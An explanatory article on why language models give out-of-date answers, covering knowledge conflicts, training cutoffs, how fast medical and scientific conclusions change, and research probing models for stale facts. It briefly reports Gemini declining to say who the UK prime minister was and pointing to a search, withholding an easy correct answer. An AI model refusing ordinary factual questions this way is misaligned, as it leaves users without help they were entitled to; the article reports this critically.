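# Out-of-date answers from language models: knowledge conflicts in news, medicine and science

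## What makes an answer out of date?

A language model is a computer program that answers questions and writes text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing writing, such as web pages, books, news reports and scientific papers. Its developers stop adding to that collection on some date, usually release the model months later, and leave it in use for months or years after that. In the meantime ministers resign and doctors change their advice, so an answer that was right when the text was collected can be wrong when a user reads it. Web search helps, but it does not remove the old facts from the model, and the web also contains many old pages.

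### The prime minister question

The correct answer to a time-sensitive question depends on when someone asks it. One example is "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" In autumn 2026 the answer was Andy Burnham. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on chatbots from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives him that title, and he spoke as prime minister at his party's conference on 29 September (Burnham, 2026, *Andy Burnham addresses party conference for the first time as Prime Minister*). The government's biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, dates his appointment to 20 July 2026. Keir Starmer, who had led Labour to victory in the 2024 general election, formally resigned the same day, according to OPB's *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026).

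Suppose a model's training data ends in March 2026, and a user asks it the question in October with web search switched off. It will very probably answer "Keir Starmer". Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in the training data. Text from July 2024 onwards repeatedly names Starmer as prime minister, so the adjusted weights make his name the likely continuation. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone ("parameter" is another word for weight). The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data, here March 2026, and no text from before then could have reported that Burnham had taken office.

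When web search is on, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine and copies some of the resulting pages into the context, the text the model reads while answering, which also includes the user's question. Fetching documents this way, from the web or a database, is called retrieval. When a model answers without retrieved documents, this is called closed-book answering. If the search returns the government's biography, the model will probably answer "Andy Burnham". The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user who asks with search off gets Starmer again.

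Search only helps if it returns a current page. ABC News' *Andy Burnham distanced himself from UK Prime Minister Starmer* (2026) had an accurate headline when it appeared in late June 2026, and search engines can still find it. The Department for Business and Trade's *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026) describes a plan to review certain official pages at least every six months, and further plans to unpublish outdated ones, but a page could still be wrong for months before anyone looked at it. Search can also return much older pages. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded chatbots' answers to news questions. One answer about bird flu, from Microsoft's Copilot, included the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and its source was a BBC article from 2006.

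A chatbot can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by pointing out that the information is missing. For *Neither facts nor function*, Logically Facts asked Google's Gemini who the prime minister was before the UK general election of July 2024. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Abstaining rules out a stale answer, but here it also withheld an easy correct one, Rishi Sunak, who had held the office since October 2022.

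### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

In the example with search, the weights make one name more likely, but the retrieved page gives another. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on such conflicts and sorts them by where the two incompatible facts are found.

In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, usually called its "memory". The March 2026 model reading the government's biography is an example. Xu and colleagues give two main causes. One is temporal misalignment, where the world has changed since the training data was collected, and the context is right. The other is misinformation, where someone has put a false document in the context, and the memory is right. If a hoaxer publishes a page announcing that some third politician has become prime minister, the model gets the same form of input as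 before, a page that contradicts its weights, but this time it should disregard the page. So neither always trusting the page nor always trusting the memory works as a rule.

The EBU and BBC study appears to contain a real case. On 30 May 2025, a journalist at the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot named Francis as the current pope, but in the same response gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025, with a link to the Dutch Wikipedia article about him. The date most likely came from the article and "current pope" from the model's weights, although this can't be proved from the response alone.

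In an inter-context conflict, the documents in the context disagree with each other. A search on Burnham might return both the June news story, with Starmer as prime minister, and the July biography, though neither writer made a mistake. Like a careful reader, a model has to compare the dates and use the later page, which it can do only if the dates were copied into the context with the text. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, who took part in the EBU and BBC study, observed that chatbots often combine articles from different times into one misleading account.

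An intra-memory conflict can arise without any documents. If the model's cutoff moved to the end of September 2026, its training data would include two years of text with Starmer as prime minister and about ten weeks of text with Burnham. The model might then answer "Starmer" when asked "Who is the prime minister?" but "Burnham" when asked "Who succeeded Keir Starmer?" Xu and colleagues characterise this kind of conflict as divergent answers to different phrasings. They trace it to inconsistencies in the training data, to the way software picks words from the model's predictions, and to knowledge editing, a technique that alters the weights to change a particular fact. For example, an edit could install Burnham as prime minister but leave Starmer as leader of the Labour Party.

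Whether a document creates a conflict depends on the model that reads it. The July biography contradicts the weights of a model with a March cutoff but may agree with those of a model trained a year later. Experimenters therefore have to check how a model answers closed-book before they can count a document as conflicting. Xu and colleagues point out that most experimenters have also created conflicts artificially, by replacing a name in a passage or having a language model write a false passage. This gives them good control, but it also means that the "new" information in many experiments is false, whereas in the prime minister case it is true.

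### Stale answers and hallucinations

An answer is stale if it was once correct and no longer is, where "correct" means supported by the best evidence available at the time. Formally, if A(q, t) is the correct answer to question q at date t, then an answer y given at date t is stale when y = A(q, s) for some earlier date s and y ≠ A(q, t). The definition does not depend on where the answer came from, so "Keir Starmer" is stale in October 2026 whether the model produced it from its weights or copied it from the June news story.

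A hallucination is a statement that neither the training data nor the context supports. If the March 2026 model had named a politician who never held the office, its answer would have been a hallucination. "Keir Starmer" is also false, but it is not a hallucination, because thousands of documents in the training data support it.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that out-of-date answers should be distinguished from hallucinations. Their paper presents *HalluLens*, a hallucination test from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They give the example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that answers Tokyo in 2021 when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer was wrong, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. But it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality (correctness measured against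 an outside source) rather than a hallucination. An answer of "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, would be a hallucination.

The reverse also happens. *ChatGPT tells users Labour has already won the election* (Newsio, 2024) carried a report by Sky News journalists who asked ChatGPT in June 2024, a month before the general election, who had won it. ChatGPT answered that Labour had won a significant victory, and it gave the same answer when they repeated and reworded the question. Labour did go on to win, but nobody had voted yet, so ChatGPT had invented the result. In the notation above, its answer matched A(q, s) only for dates s later than t, whereas a stale answer matches it for some earlier date.

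Two widely cited surveys from 2023, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, define "hallucination" broadly enough to include statements that contradict real-world facts, which would include the stale answer "Keir Starmer". This definition has some merit, because a user who gets the wrong prime minister is misled whether the answer is outdated or invented, and a checker can compare an answer with the world without seeing the training data. Bang and colleagues reply that the two problems need different fixes. A model that abstains when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but abstaining doesn't update its knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing fact. One could add that a stale fact has often appeared thousands of times in the training data, so there may be little uncertainty to trigger an abstention.

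Their definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw test questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. When the question is who holds an office, the cutoff date is a decent guide. If the press widely reported the old answer before the cutoff, the training data almost certainly contains it.

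Retrieval complicates the labels further. Suppose the government's biography is in the context and the model still answers "Keir Starmer". The training data supports the answer, so under the definition given above it is stale and not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues, however, use "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the input, even if the output is true. In their example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the Games did take place there. By that standard, the Starmer answer is also an intrinsic hallucination. It seems best to record both that the answer used to be true and that it contradicts the biography.

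Published figures often count outdated and hallucinated claims together. The press release from the EBU (2025), the association of public broadcasters that coordinated the news study, reports major accuracy issues in 20% of answers, "including hallucinated details and outdated information". That figure doesn't show how many of the errors were once true. Tests that score long answers fact by fact also combine the two kinds of error.

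### Five ways in which a fact changes

"Out of date" covers several different events, and they leave the old answer in different conditions.

A fact can be replaced. Burnham took over from Starmer, becoming the seventh prime minister in ten years, according to *UK*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (Schumacher, 2026). The old answer was true in its time and is true again with a date added, as in "Starmer was prime minister in March 2026." Related facts are also replaced together. The March 2026 model will be behind on who leads the Labour Party, and if a user asks who Andy Burnham is, it will probably describe him as the mayor of Greater Manchester.

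A reversal is different because the evidence changes while the world stays the same. For years surgeons treated knee arthritis by inserting instruments through small cuts and washing out or trimming the joint. In 2002 a team in Houston reported a trial with 180 patients, some of whom had received only the skin incisions, and found that the real operations relieved pain no better than the sham one. Adding a date to the old answer does not make it correct, because the operation had been just as ineffective before 2002, when doctors had good reason to believe it worked. The definition of a stale answer therefore has to refer to the best evidence available at the time and not simply to the truth.

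A refinement leaves most of the old answer correct. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine, lowered the age at which it recommends that adults start bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45. A model that still gives 50 is right to recommend screening, and its answer is sound for a patient of 60 but wrong for one of 46. Such errors are easy to miss because a reader with a general knowledge of the subject will notice nothing odd.

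Journals and authors can also withdraw a finding. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among patients with COVID-19. It retracted the paper about two weeks later, after outside researchers questioned the records and the authors could not get them independently checked. The retraction removed one reason to believe the drug was harmful and left the question to other studies, but it did not show that the drug was safe or effective. So there may be no new answer to replace the old one, and a model can err by citing the paper even when its conclusion about the drug is defensible.

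Finally, a fact can be new. Labour elected Burnham as its leader on 16 July 2026, and before that date the question "Who won the 2026 Labour leadership election?" had no answer. A model with a March cutoff has no old winner to offer. It can abstain, retrieve a report, or make up a name, as ChatGPT did with the 2024 election. But the same model does have an old answer to the differently worded question "Has Andy Burnham ever led the Labour Party?" That answer is "no", which was correct until that July.

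## How quickly do facts change in news, medicine and science?

The number of out-of-date answers a model gives depends on how fast the facts in a field change and how old the model's knowledge is when a user asks. Medical researchers have measured quite carefully how fast medical facts change. The evidence is patchier for news and for science in general, although the dates of past changes are enough to estimate how often a single fact changes, such as the prime minister's name.

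### News

Britain had five prime ministers between July 2016, when Theresa May took office, and July 2026, when Burnham succeeded Starmer. May and Boris Johnson lasted about three years each, Liz Truss seven weeks, Rishi Sunak twenty months and Starmer two years. Suppose a model's training cutoff fell on a random day in that decade, and eighteen months later a user asked it, closed-book, who the prime minister was. If the model named whoever held the office at the cutoff, its answer would be stale if the cutoff fell in the last eighteen months of one of the four longer terms, or at any point in Truss's. Those periods total six years and seven weeks, so the answer would be stale about 61% of the time.

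The figure for the US presidency over the same ten years is about 35%. The timing of a model's cutoff matters more than the average, because terms end on a fixed day in January. A model with a cutoff in February 2021 could name the president correctly for almost four years, barring a death or resignation, whereas one with a cutoff in December 2024 was out of date within weeks.

Other news facts change at different speeds. An earthquake's death toll can rise several times in a day, while a country hardly ever moves its capital, so a single average for "news" would be of little use.

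### Medicine

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the trials of a treatment and usually pool the results. The team looked for signals, meaning later evidence important enough to warrant an update. A signal was quantitative if adding the new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Qualitative signals included newly discovered harms and caveats that would affect doctors' decisions.

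They found a signal for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23 reviews had a signal within two years, 15 within one year, and 7 already had one on the day of publication. Reviews on heart disease and related topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. The team made these judgments without specialists in each subject, so some are open to argument.

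Studies of Cochrane reviews give much lower figures. Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews and tries to keep them current. *Investing in updating* tracked a group of its reviews for four years, in which their authors updated 70% of them, and about 9% of the updated reviews changed their conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017 reviewers had updated 293, of which 204 pooled the results for a main outcome, and only 8 of those 204 came to a different conclusion. (AI researchers have since collected questions on which Cochrane's conclusion did change into a test called MedChangeQA.)

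Much of the gap between 57% and these figures comes from differing definitions. New trials that halve a drug's estimated benefit count as a signal, but the reviewers may still conclude that the drug works. A model that repeats the old review would then give the right advice about whether to take the drug but overstate its benefit. Shojania's team also took their sample from ACP Journal Club, a digest of research useful to practising doctors, whose topics probably attract more new trials than those of the average Cochrane review.

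The Cochrane figures also leave out the reviews that nobody updated. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that only 36.7% of the reviews of treatments had ever been updated, after a median wait of 57.3 months. *Investing in updating* treats 9% as a reasonable estimate for the reviews that were never updated too, because they would have to be very different to change the overall figure much. That may be right, but if the evidence has changed and nobody has written a new review, a web search will still return the old conclusion, and the model has to find the newer trials and weigh them itself.

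Guidelines, in which expert bodies tell doctors what to do, seem to last about as long as reviews. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* estimates that about 20% of recommendations go out of date within three years. For whole guidelines from NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales, the estimate is about 14% after three years, with a median life of five years.

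### Science

Outside clinical medicine, most figures come from particular fields. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* estimates the median life of a review at just under three years in fields where researchers publish a great deal. When one group wanted to update a review of animal models of nerve pain three years after the original search, it found 11,000 new publications to screen.

Retractions are easier to count, but they are a poor measure of how fast science changes. Journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, whereas most findings go out of date when somebody runs a larger study or finds an exception. Retractions can still affect other research. A search in November 2024 found 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations.

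### From the event to the answer

News of a change of prime minister reaches the web within minutes, but conclusions from medical evidence take longer to publish. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 systematic reviews and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search for trials and publication, with a maximum of almost four years. A trial that came out the week after the search is missing from the review, so even a model that learns from the review the day it is published learns evidence that is some months old. Cochrane reviewers also publish a plan before they start, and Li and colleagues found a median of 25.6 months between the plan and the finished review.

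The next delay is between a model's cutoff and its release. For recent models it is four to six months.

| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 to 6 |
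| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4 to 5 |

The cutoffs come from the companies' pages: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only selected customers had access to GPT-6 Astra at first.

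A published cutoff is not always the training cutoff. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for its models, although for Claude Fable 5 it is the same as the training cutoff, January 2026. Google DeepMind lists a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the earlier Gemini 3 models. That is about twenty months before its release. The company doesn't list the domains, so a user can't tell from the model card which date applies to a given question.

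After a model is released, people often use it for a year or more. Anthropic has committed not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its knowledge will be at least sixteen months old. The model's knowledge about itself was out of date within days, because Anthropic suspended access to it three days after release due to US export controls. Access was restored on 1 July. Anthropic described the suspension in a notice in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places in the context before the user's question. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the notice in August. In it, Anthropic explains that Claude knows about the suspension "only from this notice".

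### How much is out of date after eighteen months?

With a rate of change and a delay, one can estimate how much of a model's knowledge has gone stale. The simplest assumption is a constant rate: each year, the same fraction of the conclusions that still hold go out of date. If half of them remain after m years, then a quarter remain after 2m years, and in general a share of 2^(−t/m) remains after t years. The share that is out of date is

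1 − 2^(−t/m).

For clinical reviews, m is 5.5 years, the median that Shojania's team found. Claude Fable 5's knowledge will be at least nearly eighteen months old by the time the model retires. At eighteen months (t = 1.5), the formula gives 1 − 2^(−0.27), or about 17%, compared with 5% on the model's release day, when t was about 0.4. In a fast-moving field with an m of three years, the figure after eighteen months is 29%. The same arithmetic applies to a factuality test, because its makers fix the gold answers on one date and researchers use it for years.

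The formula assumes a constant rate, so an old conclusion that still holds is no more likely to go out of date next year than a new one. The ages of the reviews a model learned from therefore don't affect the estimate. The 17% covers only conclusions that went out of date after the cutoff, and any answers that were already wrong by then are additional.

Compared with what Shojania's team observed, the constant rate does rather well after two years and less well before that:

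| Time after publication | Constant rate, m = 5.5 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| 2 years | 22% | 23% |

All of the early failures in excess of the constant-rate prediction were already present on the day of publication. Of the 93 reviews without a signal then, 8 acquired one in the first year, and 8 of the remaining 85 did so in the second. That is about 9% a year, somewhat less than the 12% that the constant rate predicts. When the team measured time from the end of the reviewers' search instead, only 4% of reviews had a signal after one year and 11% after two. So the early failures come mainly from the delay between search and publication, which the formula leaves out if t starts at publication.

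For NICE guidelines, assuming a constant rate greatly overstates how many go out of date in the early years. With a median life of five years, a constant rate implies that 34% are out of date after three years, but the estimated share is about 14%. Part of the reason may be that NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication, so few were declared out of date earlier. New guidelines may also actually be less likely to go out of date than old ones, because researchers need several years to plan and finish the trials that could overturn a guideline.

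The formula is also inaccurate when a set contains both fast and slow topics. If half of the conclusions have a median life of 2 years and the other half 24 years, the median for the whole set is about 5.5 years, as in Shojania's sample. After eighteen months, 22% of the conclusions are out of date, but the formula gives 17%. After ten years the formula overestimates, giving 72% instead of 61%, because nearly all the conclusions that are still current are on slow topics. The average for the whole set doesn't help a user much, because after eighteen months the chance of a stale answer is 41% for a question about a fast topic and 4% for one about a slow topic.

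These figures are not error rates for chatbots, because web search can supply the newer conclusion and users don't pick their questions at random. Users probably ask disproportionately often about things that have just changed, such as a new drug or a new prime minister, which would raise the share of out-of-date answers when a model responds without searching the web.

### How many people ask chatbots for news?

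The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. The share who use AI chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford, which the institute is part of. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the institute's chapter on the subject, calls these users a "small but growing" part of the public. Press Gazette reports from the same survey that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

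A stale answer does less damage if the reader checks it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a survey in which 44% of active users trust news generated by AI, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The others usually won't see the date on the page the chatbot used.

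## Why does a model give the old answer when it has also learned the new one?

The estimates above cover only facts that changed after a model's cutoff. A model can also give an old answer when the change came before the cutoff and appears in the training data. For example, both Starmer and Burnham appear as prime minister in the training data of the model described earlier, which has a September 2026 cutoff. If it answers "Starmer", a user can't tell whether it failed to learn about Burnham or learned about him and still gave the more familiar name. Researchers have begun to separate the two cases, though mostly in small models and with questions about office-holders.

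### Older facts have had longer to spread

Suppose the press mentioned the prime minister by name at a constant rate. By the end of September 2026, Starmer had held the office for about 106 weeks and Burnham for ten, so about 91% of the mentions in the training data would name Starmer. If a sentence gives no date, a model in training minimises its prediction error by giving "Starmer" a probability of 91% and "Burnham" 9%, and software that always picks the likelier name will answer "Starmer" every time. "Burnham" becomes the likelier name when the sentence begins "In September 2026", because almost all the matching text names him. Real coverage is less even, because a change of prime minister brings a burst of articles, but old pages stay online and other sites go on copying and citing them.

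Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for this pattern in medicine in *Facts Fade Fast*, the paper that introduced MedChangeQA. They counted how often each of some 16,500 Cochrane review titles appeared in Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the open model OLMo 2. The oldest reviews had the most mentions, and both the mean and the median count fell almost steadily with later publication years.

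The counts are only indirect evidence about conclusions. A page that only cites a review counts as much as one that explains it, and an updated Cochrane review often keeps its title, so a title search can't always separate the old version from the new. Still, something other than the cutoff seems to lower the models' scores. Vladika and colleagues put the models' cutoffs in 2023, but the models scored worse on reviews published after 2016 than on earlier ones.

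### Effective cutoffs

Earlier research had shown that a model's knowledge can be much older than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

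The developers of RedPajama, a family of open models, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in the training data, but RedPajama's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" traces the old versions of Wikipedia articles in training data to two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 snapshot contains many copies of Wikipedia text from as early as 2016. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. An old version of an article can therefore appear many times, while the official 2023 copy typically appears once.

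One comparison in the paper comes close to an experiment on how repeated exposure to a text affects what a model knows. The creators of the Pile, another training collection, deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile sharply matched Wikipedia as of that month. Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia, one of these models, trained on the Pile with the repeats removed. In these versions, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff was earlier.

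The effective cutoff also depends on the source. Newspapers seldom rewrite published articles, and for New York Times articles the method gave roughly the stated cutoff in models whose web data ended in 2020. All of these models are several generations old, and developers may have improved their filtering since then, but a stated cutoff still doesn't show how many old versions of documents the training data contains.

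A model can even associate the present with the right year while its facts lag behind. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates a model's implied current year from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, this estimate was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, while the estimate from Wikipedia perplexity was 2.71 years from it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead ask models directly about recent events to find where their knowledge ends when developers state no cutoff.

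### Why the new fact doesn't overwrite the old one

Exposure explains why an old fact is strong, but whether later training erases it seems to depend on the order of the training text. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of 25,000 people, whose employers and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Models that saw the records in chronological order knew the most recent facts well and quickly forgot the earlier ones, while models that saw the same records in random order could answer for every period.

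In chronological order, neighbouring records of a person nearly always give the same employer, so a model can predict the employer without looking at the year. In random order, two different employers may appear close together, and only the year separates them. Zhao and Zhu express the benefit of knowing the year as

R = L(without year) − L(with year) = MI(V; Y | I),

where each L is the lowest prediction error that a model could reach. The right-hand side is the mutual information, or how much the year Y reveals about the value V (here, the employer) once the model knows which person and attribute I the record concerns. R was close to zero in chronological training.

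Developers usually shuffle web text from different years, which resembles the random order. Shuffling keeps the old facts and teaches the model to use dates to choose between old and new ones. It may also make later corrections harder, since the chronologically trained models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to change or add a fact. Real web pages are messier than these biographies, and many have no date.

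### Missing or outweighed?

If a model stores both facts, a date in the question should bring out the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, built a definition on this idea. Let q be a question without a date and d a date in the newer holder's term. A model has a conflict in its memory when

P(old | q) > P(new | q) and P(new | q, d) ≫ P(old | q, d).

The first inequality means that the older name is more probable when the question has no date. The second means that the newer name is much more probable when the question has a date. When Hossain and colleagues counted cases, however, they required only that the newer name score higher. They scored each name by its average log-probability per token so that length alone would not lower a name's score.

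A model that knew neither name could satisfy both inequalities by luck. A filter therefore keeps a record only if the newer name has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5% per token, when the question includes the date. Records below this level count as missing knowledge. The filter is fairly lenient, since a four-token name could pass with a total probability of e^(−12), or about six in a million.

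The test questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Hossain and colleagues extracted 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They included a change only if the earlier holder served at least 180 days and the new term began within 60 days of the earlier one ending. In one record, François Hollande replaces Nicolas Sarkozy as French head of state in May 2012. The checks were automatic, and a manual check of 200 sampled records is not yet finished.

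The four models tested were open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Base models have been trained to continue text but not yet to answer users' questions.

| Model | Records passing the filter | Conflict rate among them | Conflict cases | Newer name recovered by a date | Newer name recovered by patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 101 | 61% | 72% |
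| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 248 | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65% | 8.5% | 481 | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 596 | 81% | 82% |

In the conflict cases, putting a date before the question made the newer name more probable 61% to 81% of the time. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" did so only 15% to 42% of the time. This fits the exposure explanation, because the word "current" appears in text from every year, whereas a date picks out text from one period.

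The way the team chose the cases makes the recovery figures less striking. In every conflict case, the model had already switched to the newer name when asked with one dated wording, "As of [date], who was ...?" The 61% to 81% comes from a second dated wording, so it mainly measures how often the model still switches when the question is rephrased.

Some of the switches may also be noise. We can calculate how often the date moved the choice in the wrong direction, from the newer name to the older, using the published screening figures for all 8,746 records. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in about 2.8% of records, while the date moved the choice from the older name to the newer in 7.3%. In the smallest model, the figures were about 1.9% and 2.4%. A date clearly helps the larger model, but many of the smallest model's "conflicts" may be accidents of wording.

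The models did not lean heavily towards old facts overall. Without a date, each gave the older name a higher score in 53% or 54% of all records, close to the 50% expected by chance. Many of the offices are obscure, so the models may often have known neither holder. Conflict was most common for heads of state, where it reached 23.5% of records in Llama-3.1-8B before filtering. For the three larger models, it was also most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. This may be because the training data contained some text about those changes but much more about the previous holders, though Hossain and colleagues did not measure how often each name appeared.

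The biggest limitation is that scoring two given names differs from answering a question. When the models wrote freely, they gave the newer name in only 1% to 15% of conflict cases with the dated wording. They often wrote something true but useless, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." A model trained to answer questions would probably do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

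In *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in models that had received such training. They asked about the same facts for different years, and the models often knew a fact for some years but not others. For recent years, accuracy fell when the models had to write the answer but held up or rose when they could choose from four options. Some of the newer facts must have been easier to recognise than to produce, though a model can also guess or rule out options. Leading the models through neighbouring years step by step recovered some facts, mainly ones that had not changed, and worked less well on those that had.

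### What activation patching shows

A date changes the model's input, so the experiments above can't show where inside the model it has its effect. Hossain and colleagues investigated this with activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 or 32 in these models, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The method has three steps:

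1. Run the model on the dated question and save the activations at one layer for the last token of the question.
2. Run it on the undated question, but replace the activations at the same layer and position with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the newer name now scores higher than the older one.

If the answer changes, the saved numbers were enough to change it, even though the question still has no date. Patching at the best layer for each model changed the answer in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. Patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect.

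Successful patching in the upper layers doesn't show that the preference for old facts is located there. By then the model has already combined the date with the rest of the question, so patching partly copies over a finished answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for patching was the last one. Hossain and colleagues also tried adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, based on the average change that a date produces. This worked at least as well in an early layer, where patching did almost nothing. It recovered 29% to 62% of the newer names, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size, so the direction of the change matters. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also uses activation patching to locate conflicting facts from the training data.

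### Can one detect a stale answer from inside the model?

If conflicts left a recognisable trace in the activations, a chatbot could search the web only when it needed to. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to identify questions on which a model had a conflict. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen non-conflict. The probe's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66 on offices that were not in its training data, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At their main threshold, it detected 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

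*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 for a similar probe on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The two probes were designed to detect different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Elbadry and colleagues call a fact "drifted" if it changed after the model's cutoff date c, or A(q, c) ≠ A(q, t) in the notation used earlier. The newer fact was never in the training data, whereas in the conflicts Hossain and colleagues studied, the model has at least some trace of both facts.

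A model cannot contain news of a resignation that happened after its cutoff, so the successful probe must rely on signs that a change was likely. Football clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners, and the test included both kinds of fact. The year in the question is another clue. Elbadry and colleagues limited the year's influence by using only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. Even within those years, a later date makes a change more likely.

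The paper's strongest evidence comes from giving identical questions to two models, one with a training cutoff before a change and one with a cutoff after it. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. The questions alone can't explain this difference, since both models got the same ones, but the probes might. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the two probes could have learned to treat the same year differently.

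The study makes a more convincing case that a model's confidence is a poor guide. Methods based on uncertainty or on general correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.57 on average. An uncertainty threshold for flagging doubtful answers missed 55% of the stale answers that named someone who had left before the training cutoff. The model was more confident in 31% of those answers than in the typical correct answer. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model abstaining when uncertain would still give many stale answers.

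### Gaps and preferences

Two answers from Llama-2, one of the models in that study, illustrate the difference. Its cutoff was September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff. Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023, so this error is a gap, because the training data could not have included the change. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel. He had left in December 2020, and the club had appointed two more coaches before the cutoff. The training data could not have shown who would be coach in 2026, but the model could have given a more recent name than Tuchel's.

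Answers like the second were common. The published counts for all six models add up to 850 stale answers on facts that had changed after the cutoff, and 454 of these named someone who had already left the position before the cutoff. (Another 2,139 answers named nobody who had ever held the position, so invented answers were a bigger problem than stale ones on these questions.) The counts don't show how many of the 454 were cases where the model preferred an old name over a later one it had also learned, because the team did not test whether the models could produce a later name.

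An out-of-date answer reflects a gap in the model's knowledge if the change came after the training cutoff, or if it came earlier but the model learned too little about it to recover the newer fact. In Hossain and colleagues' test, between 34% and 72% of the records failed the filter and fell into this second group. Rewording the question cannot fill a gap, so the newer fact has to come from outside, through retrieval or further training.

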